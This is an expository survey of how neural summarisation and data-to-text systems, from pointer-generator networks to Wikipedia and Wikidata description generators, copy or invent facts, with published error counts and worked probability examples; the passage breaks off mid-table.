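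Long names carry another risk, because the network copies one token at a time. If it gets each token of "Ingrid Moe Dahl" right 97 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole name survives with a probability of

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.91

About one name in eleven would then contain an error, and in summaries with five such names, all five would be correct only 63 per cent of the time. In practice the steps aren't independent. A network that has started to copy a phrase usually continues, so the later tokens of a name are probably less likely to be wrong than the first. Some later systems avoid the problem by copying each name as a single unit.

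### Murray, Thiem and Bedene

See and colleagues trained their networks on about 287,000 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, using each article's bullet-point highlights as the reference summary. One test article reports that the tennis player Andy Murray beat Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1 in Miami. It also mentions that Thiem had lost to Aljaz Bedene in an earlier tournament.

The baseline generated a summary in which Murray beat Bedene, with an unknown-word marker for the first name and a first-set score of 6-3. Bedene is in the article but wasn't Murray's opponent. "Thiem" was outside the vocabulary and "Bedene" was in it, so the baseline couldn't produce the right surname and used another tennis player's instead. The pointer-generator with coverage produced a summary in which Murray "defeated dominic thiem", with the correct score. "Defeated" doesn't appear in the article, so the network generated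 the verb and copied the names.

Based on such examples, See and colleagues wrote that their network almost always copied details correctly and that there were "no fabrications". But they didn't count errors, and one of their examples is less accurate than they suggest. In the source article, Muhammadu Buhari, then newly elected president of Nigeria, promises to fight corruption across the country and curb violence in the northeast. The pointer-generator without coverage wrote that he planned to fight "corruption in the northeast part of nigeria". Every word is in the article, but the network attached the region to the wrong promise.

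What they did measure was mainly overlap with the reference summaries:

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without copying | 31.3 | 11.8 | 28.8 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.4 | 15.7 | 33.4 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.5 | 17.3 | 36.4 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.3 | 17.7 | 36.6 |

Copying raised ROUGE-1 by five points, and coverage added another three. Using the article's first three sentences as the summary still scored higher than any of the networks, because news articles put the main facts at the top.

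### Error counts with and without copying

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020) published the first detailed count of errors in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, which compared ten systems on 150 CNN/*Daily Mail* articles. They hired three annotators with a background in linguistics and didn't tell them which system had written which summary. The annotators marked each faulty passage and assigned it to one of eight types. A statement counted as an extrinsic error only if it was both absent from the article and false, which is stricter than the usual definition.

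| System | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic errors | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without copying | 304 | 42 | 31.9 |
| Pointer-generator | 14 | 0 | 38.9 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 16 | 0 | 39.9 |
| Bottom-Up | 68 | 4 | 41.2 |
| BertSumExtAbs | 7 | 0 | 41.9 |
| BART | 2 | 0 | 43.3 |
| First three sentences | 0 | 0 | 41.6 |

The network made about two intrinsic errors per summary without copying, and one for every eleven summaries with it. This is the strongest result in favour of the pointer-generator, because it is a direct count of errors and the two networks are nearly the same apart from the copying. Huang and colleagues also write that copying leads to more needless material in the summary, but they counted fewer such passages with copying (117) than without it (125).

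The Bottom-Up system also copies words, but it first selects which parts of the article it may copy from. It scored higher on ROUGE than either pointer-generator and made four to five times as many intrinsic errors. One article reports that a court granted bail to Phillip Pama, who allegedly killed his neighbour, Leon Yeaman. In Bottom-Up's summary, the court granted bail to Yeaman instead. Huang and colleagues suggest that the preselection leaves the network with too little of the article to identify who did what.

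BertSumExtAbs and BART have no separate copy mechanism, yet they made the fewest errors of the systems that compose their own sentences. Both contain parts that were pretrained, meaning that they learned from large amounts of other text before their training on summaries. BART, for example, learned to restore passages that its developers had scrambled. By 2020, then, a network could reproduce names accurately without a component built for copying.

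A larger study found the same drop but many more errors. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three crowd workers judge every sentence of the summaries of 250 CNN/*Daily Mail* articles. They found at least one error in 74 per cent of summaries from a network without copying, 26 per cent of those from the pointer-generator and 27 per cent of those from BART. The rates based on Huang and colleagues' figures would be at most 9 per cent for the pointer-generator and about 1 per cent for BART. Part of the gap arises because Pagnoni and colleagues also counted pronouns that refer to nobody in particular and sentences too garbled to check. The error rate therefore depends heavily on who counts the errors, but copying removed most of them in both studies.

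### False sentences made of copied words

The pointer-generator gets much of this accuracy by copying long passages. See and colleagues found that it reproduced whole article sentences 35 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for the reference summaries. In *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019) found that about 65 per cent of the same network's p_gen values lay between 0.1 and 0.2, and that only 0.13 per cent of the words in its summaries were missing from the article.

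Chawla and colleagues then showed 100 of the summaries, with the articles, to three annotators. A majority found factual errors in eight summaries, and the annotators also reported incomplete sentences in 22. The printed examples of errors consist almost entirely of copied text. In one, the network began with a sentence about Senator Rand Paul announcing his presidential campaign in Louisville, Kentucky. After the comma, it switched to another sentence that also began with a city and a state, which moved the aftermath of Michael Brown's shooting from Ferguson, Missouri, to Kentucky. In another, the video game *Space Invaders* "was developed in japan 's corridors of power", where the article describes politicians discussing unidentified flying objects.

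Chawla and colleagues call this the shunting effect and trace it to the attention formula, in which only h_i differs between article tokens at any given step. If the encoder gives two occurrences of a word nearly the same vector, they get nearly the same attention. The network can then copy up to the shared word in one sentence and continue from that word in another.

A biography contains many repeated phrases that the network could continue in more than one way. If the article says that Dahl was born in Bergen and later that her sister was born in Oslo, the network could follow "born in" with either city. The same may hold for "died in", "moved to" and "in 1901".

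Other networks that copy have made the kinds of errors that could appear in a bad encyclopedia entry. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes a summary saying that the world's oldest person "has died on March 5, 1898", which is her date of birth. Huang and colleagues quote a pointer-generator summary saying that Queen Elizabeth II "has been encouraged to wear one [a riding helmet] because of her hair", but the article gives her hair as the reason she refused.

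To reduce these jumps, Chawla and colleagues used software to find every mention of each person or thing in the article, then changed the attention formula to favour moves between words connected with the same person or thing. Annotators rated the new summary as more factually correct for 31 of the 100 articles, including seven of the eight where the original summary had an error. This is promising, but the test was small, and Chawla and colleagues don't say how many new errors the method introduced.

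Durmus and colleagues tested how faithful the pointer-generator is when it isn't copying whole sentences. They left out every sentence that was an exact copy or an unbroken piece of an article sentence, which excluded 70 per cent of the network's output. Of the judgements on the remaining sentences, 70 per cent were that the sentence was faithful. If the copied sentences were all faithful, the overall figure would be a respectable 91 per cent or about that. BertSum, a pretrained system, scored 95 per cent on its own remaining sentences, even though it reworded them more.

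A new method that appears to make summaries more accurate may simply copy more from the source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, therefore compared systems with a control that copied to the same degree. Several methods proposed for improving faithfulness didn't consistently beat it. Much of the pointer-generator's advantage on CNN/*Daily Mail* might disappear in such a comparison, although a network without copying could not have written the rare names at all.

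### Why the BBC summaries went wrong

XSum, short for "extreme summarisation", is a set of about 227,000 BBC articles. The reference summary is the article's first sentence, and the source is everything after it. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check summaries of 500 of these articles for content that the source didn't support. They counted a summary as unfaithful if all three had marked at least one word in common. The figures are percentages of summaries:

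| Writer | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network, no copying | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer, no copying or pretraining | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S, pretrained | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The pointer-generator added unsupported content less often than the other two networks without pretraining, but still did so in nearly two thirds of its summaries. It did no better than them on intrinsic errors, which include swapped names. Pagnoni and colleagues, who required only a majority of annotators to agree on an error, found errors in more than 96 per cent of the pointer-generator's XSum summaries.

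One of its summaries is of an article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. The summary described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and as the winner of the election. The pointer-generator could have copied "Zac" from the article. UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so the network had probably learned to follow the party's name with "leader Nigel" and then copied the surname from the article.

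When Maynez and colleagues also accepted true statements that were not in the source, 34.7 per cent of BertS2S's summaries were acceptable, against 27.3 per cent for the pointer-generator. Most of BertS2S's lead came from background knowledge. If every statement needs support in the source, as in an encyclopedia, the figures are 26.9 and 24.7 per cent.

The reference summaries explain most of the difference from CNN/*Daily Mail*. Durmus and colleagues found that 12 per cent of the words in the CNN/*Daily Mail* references were missing from the article, compared with 39 per cent in XSum. Journalists often give a person's full name, the place and the date in the opening sentence, then assume the reader knows them. XSum's creators removed that sentence from the source, so the network often had nothing to copy. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) also notes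 that models trained on XSum may be unable to recover everything in the reference.

The journalists' own sentences fail the test for this reason, although they are presumably true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that checking only against the source is unfair to human writers, because they more often add outside facts on purpose to give context, while language models more often invent details. Even so, a network trained on such references learns to add unsupported details, as networks trained on WikiBio did.

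Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, measured how this changed the pointer-generator itself. They compared See and colleagues' network, trained on CNN/*Daily Mail*, with another of the same kind that they trained on XSum. The average p_gen was 0.20 in the first and 0.83 in the second. The XSum network copied little except proper names and the openings of quotations. Copying still helped it with rare names, but it composed the sentences around them from its vocabulary. In one summary of an article about a rollercoaster crash, it wrote that firefighters "are continuing to search for a man", although the rescue was already over. Wilber and colleagues suggest that it had learned a phrase common in other news stories.

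They also forced the CNN/*Daily Mail* network to copy less, by setting a minimum for p_gen:

new p_gen = minimum + (1 − minimum) × old p_gen

For an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling, the unchanged network correctly copied that he had scored six goals that season. When its probability of generating a word rather than copying one was kept at 0.75 or higher, it wrote six in one sentence and three in the next. At a probability of 1, which rules out copying, it opened with an invented match between Manchester United and Manchester City, and gave Sterling's age as 19 instead of 20 and his goals as four and then three.

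In the Dahl example, a minimum of 0.75 raises p_gen from 0.2 to 0.8. Oslo's probability falls to 0.18 and Bergen's to 0.06, which makes Oslo three times as likely as Bergen, up from less than twice as likely. A minimum of 1 reduces Bergen's probability to 0.

Because the experiment changes only the amount of copying, it is unusually direct evidence that copying was keeping the facts right. However, it covers only a handful of articles and probably exaggerates the effect, because the network was trained with copying available. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, using human judgements of 10,200 summaries that they had forced to depart from the source by varying amounts. Accuracy generally fell as the wording moved further from the source, but the rate of decline depended partly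 on the training data.

### From news to encyclopedia articles

These older results from news summarisation give some idea of what to expect from Wikipedia. Researchers who use a Wikipedia introduction as the reference and the rest of the article as the source are repeating the design of XSum. When only the introduction gives a person's full name or exact dates, the network again has nothing to copy and learns to supply such details anyway. Frefel's filter, which kept only German articles whose introductions shared enough wording with the body, should make the data more like CNN/*Daily Mail*. A pointer-generator trained on such pairs would probably copy more and invent less, though the news studies can't show by how much.

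Copying would help less with these biographies than it did with news. The first three sentences of a news story usually make a fair summary, and See and colleagues' network took only the first 400 tokens of each article as input, which improved its scores. A biography without its introduction tends to start with childhood. The first 400 tokens about Dahl might cover her birth in Bergen and her schooling but stop before her work as a botanist or her death in Oslo. The network can't copy text outside its input, so it would have to fill in her profession from whatever is common in other biographies.

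## A pointer network for knowledge-base facts: Point at the Triple

A knowledge base stores facts as tuples, such as (Dahl, born in, Bergen) and (Dahl, died in, Oslo). As in an infobox, every name is labelled with its role. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at the University of Southampton and their partners built two systems that write the opening of a Wikipedia article from such facts. The first, Neural Wikipedian, copied only rare names, and only after the network had finished writing. The second, Point at the Triple, copied names as it wrote. Its summaries were more fluent and covered more of the facts, but the evidence doesn't show that they contradicted those facts less often.

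### Filling the gaps afterwards

*Neural Wikipedian* (Vougiouklis, Elsahar and colleagues, 2018) trained networks to write two-sentence biographies. In the training data, 256,850 biographies were paired with facts from DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia, and 358,908 with facts from Wikidata. The networks have a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and common names. For a rarer name, they output a placeholder, which a program later replaces with the name from a matching fact.

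The risk depends on how much the placeholder specifies. Suppose Bergen and Oslo were both too rare for the vocabulary, and placeholders gave only the entity's type. The network would write "born in [city]" and "died in [city]". Both cities fit both gaps, so a program that filled them at random would swap the birthplace and place of death half the time.

Neural Wikipedian avoids this swap because its placeholders also name the relation, and only Bergen fits one labelled "birthplace, city". The program still chooses at random when several facts match the same label. For the English actress Barbara Flynn, one version of the network wrote that she "is best known for her roles in" two television series, with a placeholder for each, and the program filled them with *Beiderbecke Trilogy* and *Open All Hours*. She appeared in both, but the facts about her include other series and don't rank them,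 so they don't support "best known".

Common names don't go through placeholders. If Bergen and Oslo are in the vocabulary, the network writes them like any other word, from a single vector that compresses all the facts. It can then write "born in Oslo" for someone born in Bergen because Oslo is the likelier word.

Another version said that Flynn was best known for a role in the soap opera *EastEnders*, which doesn't appear in her facts. Vougiouklis and colleagues traced this to training summaries that contain information missing from their facts, as WikiBio's do. *EastEnders* appears 197 times in the DBpedia set's summaries, but in only five of those cases does it also appear in the accompanying facts.

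Seven researchers rated summaries of 15 fact sets from each knowledge base. They counted contradicted facts and added facts, and divided each count by the number of facts in the input. For the four DBpedia versions, contradictions ranged from 0.017 to 0.050 and additions from 0.112 to 0.145. With ten input facts, that is slightly more than one added fact per summary, but only one contradiction in every two to six summaries.

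### Pointing at a fact and choosing its wording

A pointer-generator can copy common names as well as rare ones, but a knowledge base usually has one standard label for each thing. A network that can only copy labels may therefore write that Dahl was "a Norway botanist". In *Point at the Triple*, Vougiouklis, Maddalena and colleagues (2020) addressed this by giving their network several wordings that Wikipedia's editors had used for each common name. For the United States, these are "United States", "American" and "U.S." A rare name has only its label. The network copies each wording as a unit, so it can't stop partway through one that is several words long.

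The network mixes writing and copying through p_gen, as See and colleagues' does. Here, however, P_vocab covers the copyable wordings as well as the ordinary vocabulary, and the copying term q depends only on the attention that the wording's fact receives:

q(wording) = exp(attention on its fact) ÷ (sum of exp(attention) over all available wordings)

Suppose the network has generated "Dahl was a" and can use four facts. The fact about her country has two wordings, and the facts for Bergen, Oslo and "botanist" have one each. The country fact gets 0.85 of the attention and the other three get 0.05 each. Let p_gen be 0.5, and let P_vocab be 0.60 for "Norwegian", 0.10 for "Norway" and 0.02 for "Oslo".

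| Next word | By writing | By copying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Norway | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Oslo | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The copying term favours the country over Oslo but treats its two wordings alike. P_vocab picks the one that fits the sentence.

The formula also limits how much pointing can influence the output. Attention weights lie between 0 and 1, so exp(attention) lies between 1 and about 2.72, and a fact with all the attention gets less than three times the copying weight of a fact with none. After "born in", the copying term can therefore favour Bergen only modestly, so ruling out Oslo depends heavily on P_vocab.

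The stored wordings can introduce errors. In an example about a Bosnian village, they list "CET", "cet" and "UTC+2" as ways of writing Central European Time. That zone is one hour ahead of UTC, and two only in summer, so the network could point at the right fact and still give the wrong offset. In the same example, the annotation software recognised only the first word of "Bosnia and Herzegovina". The network must copy "Bosnia" and then write the rest from its vocabulary, so it could leave the name incomplete.

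### Better wording and more facts

The team used the DBpedia biographies again and built a second dataset of 864,862 articles from the whole of Wikipedia. They compared two versions of Point at the Triple with Neural Wikipedian and with an adaptation of See and colleagues' network that had one wording per name. One of the new versions also keeps common names in its ordinary vocabulary, so it can write "American" when the only relevant fact is a birth in Brooklyn. The figures are BLEU scores on the test articles:

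| System | Biographies | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Wikipedian | 16.07 | 17.73 |
| Adapted pointer-generator, one wording | 21.14 | 18.30 |
| Point at the Triple | 21.26 | 18.95 |
| Point at the Triple, names also in vocabulary | 21.34 | 19.09 |

On the validation and test articles, the new systems beat the adapted pointer-generator by 0.59 to 0.79 BLEU points for all of Wikipedia, and by less for biographies. Editors of biographies used the most common wording for a name 93 per cent of the time, so alternative wordings seldom helped. But replacing "United States" with "American" can raise BLEU without making a summary more accurate.

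The pointer network scored five points higher than Neural Wikipedian on biographies but only about half a point higher on the larger set. Vougiouklis and colleagues note that summaries outside biography contain few names that the network could copy from the facts, about 1.8 on average. The pointer systems also use attention, which Neural Wikipedian lacks, so copying may not account for all of the improvement.

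For each of 32 sets of at least six facts, the team had ten paid online workers compare summaries from the four systems. The workers ranked the summaries from best to worst for fluency. For coverage and contradiction, they checked each input fact, and the majority decided whether the summary included or contradicted it.

| Writer | Average fluency rank (1 is best) | Facts covered | Facts contradicted |
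|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Wikipedian | 2.67 | 27.5% | 0.35% |
| Adapted pointer-generator | 2.83 | 32.6% | 1.04% |
| Point at the Triple | 2.38 | 36.1% | 1.14% |
| Point at the Triple, names also in vocabulary | 2.13 | 37.1% | 1.40% |
| Wikipedia | not ranked | 53.1% | 0.01% |

Both new systems were significantly more fluent than the two older ones, and both covered significantly more facts than Neural Wikipedian. The adapted pointer-generator was the least fluent, behind even the system with no pointer. This supports the team's view that copying a single fixed label makes sentences clumsy.

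### How little 32 summaries say about contradictions

The differences in contradictions were not statistically significant. Neural Wikipedian had the lowest rate, but that is weak evidence against pointing. Only 12 summaries across the four systems contained any fact marked as contradicted, and ten of those contained just one. Neural Wikipedian's 0.35 per cent is exactly what one contradicted fact in a set of nine would produce when averaged over 32 sets:

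(1 ÷ 9) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.0035

If so, the other 11 summaries came from three systems, an average of fewer than four each. If one system contradicted its facts in 1 of 32 summaries and another in 4 of 32, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.35, so chance alone could easily produce such a gap. The second system would need 8 faulty summaries to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold. A study of this size could therefore miss a fourfold difference in error rate.

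In a second study, one version of Point at the Triple had no contradictions in 32 biographies. A sample this small is still compatible with contradictions in up to about 9 per cent of summaries.

The marks were also unreliable. When the team checked them, they found that participants had marked some facts as contradicted only because the summary left them out. A system that covers more facts has more chances to get one wrong, which could offset any gain in accuracy per fact.

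The study indicates that outright contradictions were uncommon in all four systems. Participants checked only whether the text conflicted with the facts provided, so the study did not measure invented details. In the earlier ratings of Neural Wikipedian, which did count such details, they were at least about three times as common as contradictions.

### Choosing a fact, then a word within it

Bhowmik and de Melo (2019), in *Be Concise and Precise*, divided copying into two explicit steps. Their network writes very short descriptions, such as "street in budapest", from Wikidata facts. At each step it selects the single fact with the most attention and then a word within that fact. To write an ordinary word instead, it selects a special entry, the average of all the facts, and draws on a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. The probability of a word is therefore

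P(word) = P(fact) × P(word | fact)

If the network selects the fact about Dahl's birthplace, it can't copy Oslo, because Oslo belongs to another fact. Point at the Triple, which mixes the weights of all the facts, separates them less strictly.

The network needs training labels that show which fact each word came from, and a program assigns them by matching words. When a word occurs in several facts, the program uses the first. For someone who was born and died in Oslo, it would label every "Oslo" with the same fact, whether the text gives the place of birth or of death. Bhowmik and de Melo looked through the labels and found most of them sensible, but they don't give an error rate.

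On a dataset of 10,000 varied entries, the pointer network scored 51.9 BLEU, against 46.2 for a network that couldn't copy. The gap was much wider, at 55.5 against 24.0, on eight kinds of entry that often need a name from the facts, including albums, books, paintings and streets. The network without copying also lacked the labels linking words to facts, so copying may not account for all of the difference.

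In the printed examples, an older network without copying described an album by the band Hypocrisy as an "album by michelangelo", and the newer one wrote "album by song". The copying network got the band right, but it copies one word at a time, and it shortened the novelist Richard K. Morgan to "richard k" and the painter Eustache Le Sueur to "eustache le". These are real cases of the clipped name in the Dahl example. Point at the Triple would copy these names whole if the stored labels were complete.

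In *Precise Description Generation for Knowledge Base Entities with Local Pointer Network*, Yeh, Huang and Chen (2018) tried to rule out extra facts. Their network reads only the names of the relations, such as "profession" and "album", and writes a sentence with slots for the values. It can use only slots from the input, each at most once. This prevents unwanted slots and the random choice between two matching facts. But the network still chooses the words around the slots freely, so they can still introduce errors, as when the word-count model wrongly called Parker-Rhodes a cricketer.

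### Generated openings in smaller Wikipedias

Editions of Wikipedia with few editors have the most to gain from such systems. Kaffee, Elsahar and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Wikipedia Summaries for Underserved Languages from Wikidata*, adapted Neural Wikipedian to write first sentences in Arabic and Esperanto. They simplified the placeholders to name only the relation. If several facts share that relation, the program again picks one at random.

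This rule would keep the program from confusing Dahl's towns, but it might still confuse her relatives. The input includes facts in which the article's subject comes second, such as (Olav, child, Dahl). If it also contained (Dahl, child, Kari), both facts would match a "child" placeholder, and the program could present Olav, Dahl's father, as her child. Neural Wikipedian prevents this by recording in each placeholder which side of the fact the name comes from.

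The placeholders greatly increased what the system could express. According to Kaffee, Vougiouklis and Simperl (2022), in *Using Natural Language Generation to Bootstrap Missing Wikipedia Articles*, the vocabulary alone could reproduce 3.7 per cent of the Esperanto sentences used in development and 8.7 per cent of the Arabic ones. Placeholders raised these shares to 44.5 and 30.4 per cent. But BLEU on the test articles rose by only 0.1 points in Esperanto and 0.3 in Arabic, so being able to write a name evidently didn't ensure that the system wrote the right sentence around it.

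Readers nevertheless usually judged that the generated sentences could be from Wikipedia. The researchers showed 27 readers in each language a mixture of generated sentences, real Wikipedia sentences and news, and asked whether each could be part of Wikipedia. In Arabic, 77 per cent of judgements on generated sentences were positive, compared with 74 per cent for real Wikipedia sentences. In Esperanto the figures were 69 and 84 per cent. Few readers finished the survey, and only three of the Esperanto readers rated more than half of the sentences. The questions covered style and fluency but not factual accuracy.

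Kaffee and colleagues then interviewed ten experienced editors from the Arabic, Swedish, Hebrew, Persian, Indonesian and Ukrainian Wikipedias. Each editor read a page with a short opening sentence and a table of Wikidata facts, then wrote an introduction based on that page. They learned only afterwards where the sentence came from. The editors reused much of the sentence, even when it contained markers for missing words, but they didn't check whether it was correct or ask where it came from.

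That is worrying for invented details, since the table of facts was on the same page. However, only the four Arabic editors saw a sentence the network had written. For the other languages, the researchers took the real Wikipedia sentence about Marrakesh and removed up to two words to imitate the network's gaps. Those six editors had no machine-made inventions to catch, so the study can't show how many they would have noticed. It does suggest that an *EastEnders* role, or a father listed as a child, could pass from a generated draft into an article without anyone checking it against the facts beside it.

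## Short summaries of Wikipedia text in German and English

For a German summarisation contest in 2019, Venzin and colleagues trained a pointer-generator network on nearly 100,000 Wikipedia articles, each paired with its introduction. The network could copy any word it read, but it still fabricated facts. The team added a component meant to keep it to the article's facts, yet two of the three summaries they published are wrong. Later English systems write even shorter texts, often only four or five words, and most have no separate copy mechanism. They also get facts wrong, sometimes by copying words from the source that describe someone else.

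### A second encoder for extracted facts

The added component comes from *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017), a study of networks that shorten the first sentence of a news story into a headline. Nearly 30 per cent of the headlines from a leading network of the time had factual errors. In one case, the original sentence was about the UN refugee agency withdrawing from a joint scheme for returning refugees, but the network's headline had the agency "pulled out of bosnia".

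Cao and colleagues used software to extract short statements from each sentence, mostly consisting of a subject, verb and object, and gave them to the network along with the sentence itself. They report that this cut the number of false headlines by 80 per cent, which would bring the rate down to about 6 per cent. These figures are little help in predicting results for a German article of several hundred words, because they apply to single English news sentences and to a network that couldn't copy.

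Venzin and colleagues couldn't use the same extraction tool, because it doesn't work for German. Their program analyses the grammar of each sentence, pairs verbs with their subjects and objects, and joins the pairs that share a verb. It should then discard any statement without a named entity.

Their example shows how much this can lose. The original sentence describes party coalitions formed after local elections in 2009 and 2014, and names five cities. The program reduced it to two statements, roughly "coalitions worked Mönchengladbach and Remscheid" and "alliances formed". These omit three of the cities and both years, and the second contains no named entity.

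A second encoder reads these statements, with its own attention. At each step the network therefore has two context vectors, one for the article and one for the extracted facts, and a gate g mixes them:

g = σ(W × [article context, fact context] + b)

combined context = g × article context + (1 − g) × fact context

The model learns W and b during training. The gate g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, so the balance between article and facts can differ for each entry of the vectors. Where g is 0.7, an article entry of 0.2 and a fact entry of 0.9 combine to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

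The combined vector affects which vocabulary word the network would generate and how likely it is to generate a word rather than copy one. But the copying probabilities are still the attention weights on the article's tokens, so the extracted facts can't directly change which token the network copies at that step.

In the earlier example, copying had 80 per cent of the weight, and the attention was 0.5 on Oslo and 0.3 on Bergen. Suppose that Bergen is in the vocabulary, and that a correctly extracted fact about Dahl's birth raises Bergen's vocabulary probability to 0.9 and lowers Oslo's to 0. Bergen's overall probability is then 0.42, only just above Oslo's 0.40. If Bergen is missing from the vocabulary, the fact can't make it more probable than Oslo.

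### Two wrong summaries out of three

Venzin and colleagues printed three summaries together with the source articles. In English, they amount to the following:

| Subject | Generated summary | Source article |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Sullivan Cox | US politician who represented Ohio in the House of Representatives from 1857 to 1865 | Agrees, but he later represented New York for longer |
| Karl Georg Heinrich von Hoym | Prussian general | Prussian minister in charge of Silesia |
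| Lower Saxony's agency for civic education | Corporation of the state's ministry of science and culture in Gelsenkirchen | Public institution under that ministry, based in Hanover |

Everything in the Cox summary is correct, but it leaves out the about 18 years he represented New York in Congress. The network read only the first 400 tokens of each article, but by a rough count those tokens cover his New York elections up to the 1880s, so the limit probably doesn't explain the omission. The summary sentence follows a pattern with room for one state and one pair of dates, and the network filled it with the first set in the article.

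Von Hoym's military career lasted a few weeks. He joined a cavalry regiment as an officer cadet in July 1761, and its commander advised him to leave because he looked frail. By 8 August he had a junior post in the civil administration. The word "General" occurs in the article about him only as part of "Generalfeldmarschall", another man's rank, which the network treats as a different token.

The network must therefore have written "General" from its vocabulary, although it could have copied "Minister" from the part of the article it read. This is the same kind of error as calling Dahl a zoologist. Presumably many of the Prussian noblemen in the training articles were generals.

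Gelsenkirchen, by contrast, is a swapped name. The article gives the agency's address in Hanover and, two sentences later, mentions Gelsenkirchen because the agency's director used to run an educational organisation there. Gelsenkirchen isn't even in Lower Saxony. The network may have copied the name or generated it from its 60,000-word vocabulary, which could well include a large city. The same sentence also gets the agency's legal form wrong, replacing the article's "Anstalt" (institution) with "Körperschaft" (corporation), a word the article doesn't contain.

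The fact encoder should have helped here, but the extraction step may have removed the relevant fact. This is a guess, because Venzin and colleagues don't print the facts extracted from this article. The article gives the address in a clause like "the seat is located in the centre of Hanover", with a reflexive verb in German and the place after a preposition. In the published extraction example, a clause of this form lost both its cities. If the program reduced this one to "seat is located", it would contain no named entity, and the filter should have discarded it.

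The team also made errors harder to see by setting the probability of the unknown-word marker to zero. The network sometimes produced this marker when no word was a clear candidate to copy or write, and the change forces it to use its second choice instead. The reader then gets a complete sentence that may contain a wrong word, whereas the marker would have shown that something was missing.

The team chose the three examples and gave no count for a larger sample, so the two wrong summaries don't establish an error rate. They also didn't compare the network with and without the fact encoder, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. Overall, they judged most summaries to be relevant and grammatical, and the von Hoym summary is both.

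Other researchers can't simply run the missing test because, according to Aumiller, Fan and Gertz (2023), Venzin and colleagues never released their system. For *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, Aumiller, Fan and Gertz tried to find every German summarization system. Most of those they could run copied passages straight from the beginning of the text, produced badly broken grammar or made factual errors.

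They also found that more than half of the most popular German training set, a collection of news articles, was unsuitable for teaching a system to write its own summaries. Some of the reference summaries were just passages from the article. Removing unsuitable examples could lower a system's ROUGE-1 score by more than 20 points, so a good part of the original score came from faulty test data.

### Choosing the description closest to the source

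Many Wikidata entries have a description of a few words, such as "river system in North America" for the Mississippi, which Wikipedia's mobile version displays at the top of the article. *WikiDes* (Ta, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) collected about 80,000 English examples. In each, the source is the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article, which averages 82 words, and the reference summary is the Wikidata description, which averages 4.5 words.

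The researchers trained versions of BART and T5, both pretrained networks without a separate copy mechanism, to write the descriptions. In a second stage, the generator produces five candidates for each paragraph, and another network, the ranker, picks one, favouring candidates close to the paragraph in wording, meaning or both.

Ta and colleagues tested the method on topics that didn't occur in training and on a random mixture of topics. The figures are ROUGE-1 scores, measured first against the paragraph and then against the human description, for the version that ranks by wording:

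| Test | Compared with | Before ranking | After ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics (T5) | Source paragraph | 13.2 | 25.4 |
| New topics (T5) | Human description | 38.3 | 44.5 |
| Mixed topics (BART) | Source paragraph | 14.1 | 16.4 |
| Mixed topics (BART) | Human description | 55.4 | 67.8 |

The human descriptions scored only about 14 against the paragraph. This means that on new topics, the ranker chose descriptions that overlapped with the source nearly twice as much as the human ones did.

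Much of this rise could come from length. If every word of a description of n words occurs in a paragraph of 82 words, its ROUGE-1 score against the paragraph is

2n ÷ (n + 82)

A five-word description scores 11.5 on the 100-point scale and a twelve-word description scores 25.5, even though both consist entirely of words from the source. Ta and colleagues note that the ranker tends to choose longer descriptions. Longer descriptions can contain more facts, but also more errors.

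Three postgraduate students evaluated 100 samples. For each, they chose between the human description and the generated one, then rated their choice from 1 to 5. One criterion, correctness, covered both grammar and facts. The average was 4.70 before ranking and 4.52 after it.

Most of these ratings are for descriptions written by people. Before ranking, the students chose the generated description only 24 per cent of the time, so the 4.70 mainly reflects human work. After ranking, they chose the generated description 45 per cent of the time. The ratings therefore don't show that ranking made the generated descriptions less accurate.

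The change in this mixture could produce the whole drop. For example, if human descriptions averaged 4.9 in both rounds and generated ones 4.1, the overall averages would be 4.7 and 4.5. Ta and colleagues don't give separate averages, so the 4.9 and 4.1 are only illustrative. The students' choices do show that they liked the ranked descriptions better.

The students also disagreed about correctness. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.23 before ranking and −0.09 after it. Alpha can be low when nearly all ratings are high, because the ratings vary so little. Even so, a difference of 0.18 points between ratings this unreliable doesn't show whether ranking affected accuracy.

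### "Geographical feature" and other disputed errors

Ta and colleagues print seven faulty descriptions. Four contain repeated words, including "Malaysia clock clock clock" for Malaysian Standard Time. One of these four also contains an invented detail, linking a class of metal compounds to "protein-coding", which the source paragraph doesn't mention.

The other three put the subject in a category that Ta and colleagues reject:

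| Subject | Generated description | Category in the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| National Office of Statistics, Algeria | statistical service | ministry |
| Bergen Region, Norway | geographical feature | statistical metropolitan region |
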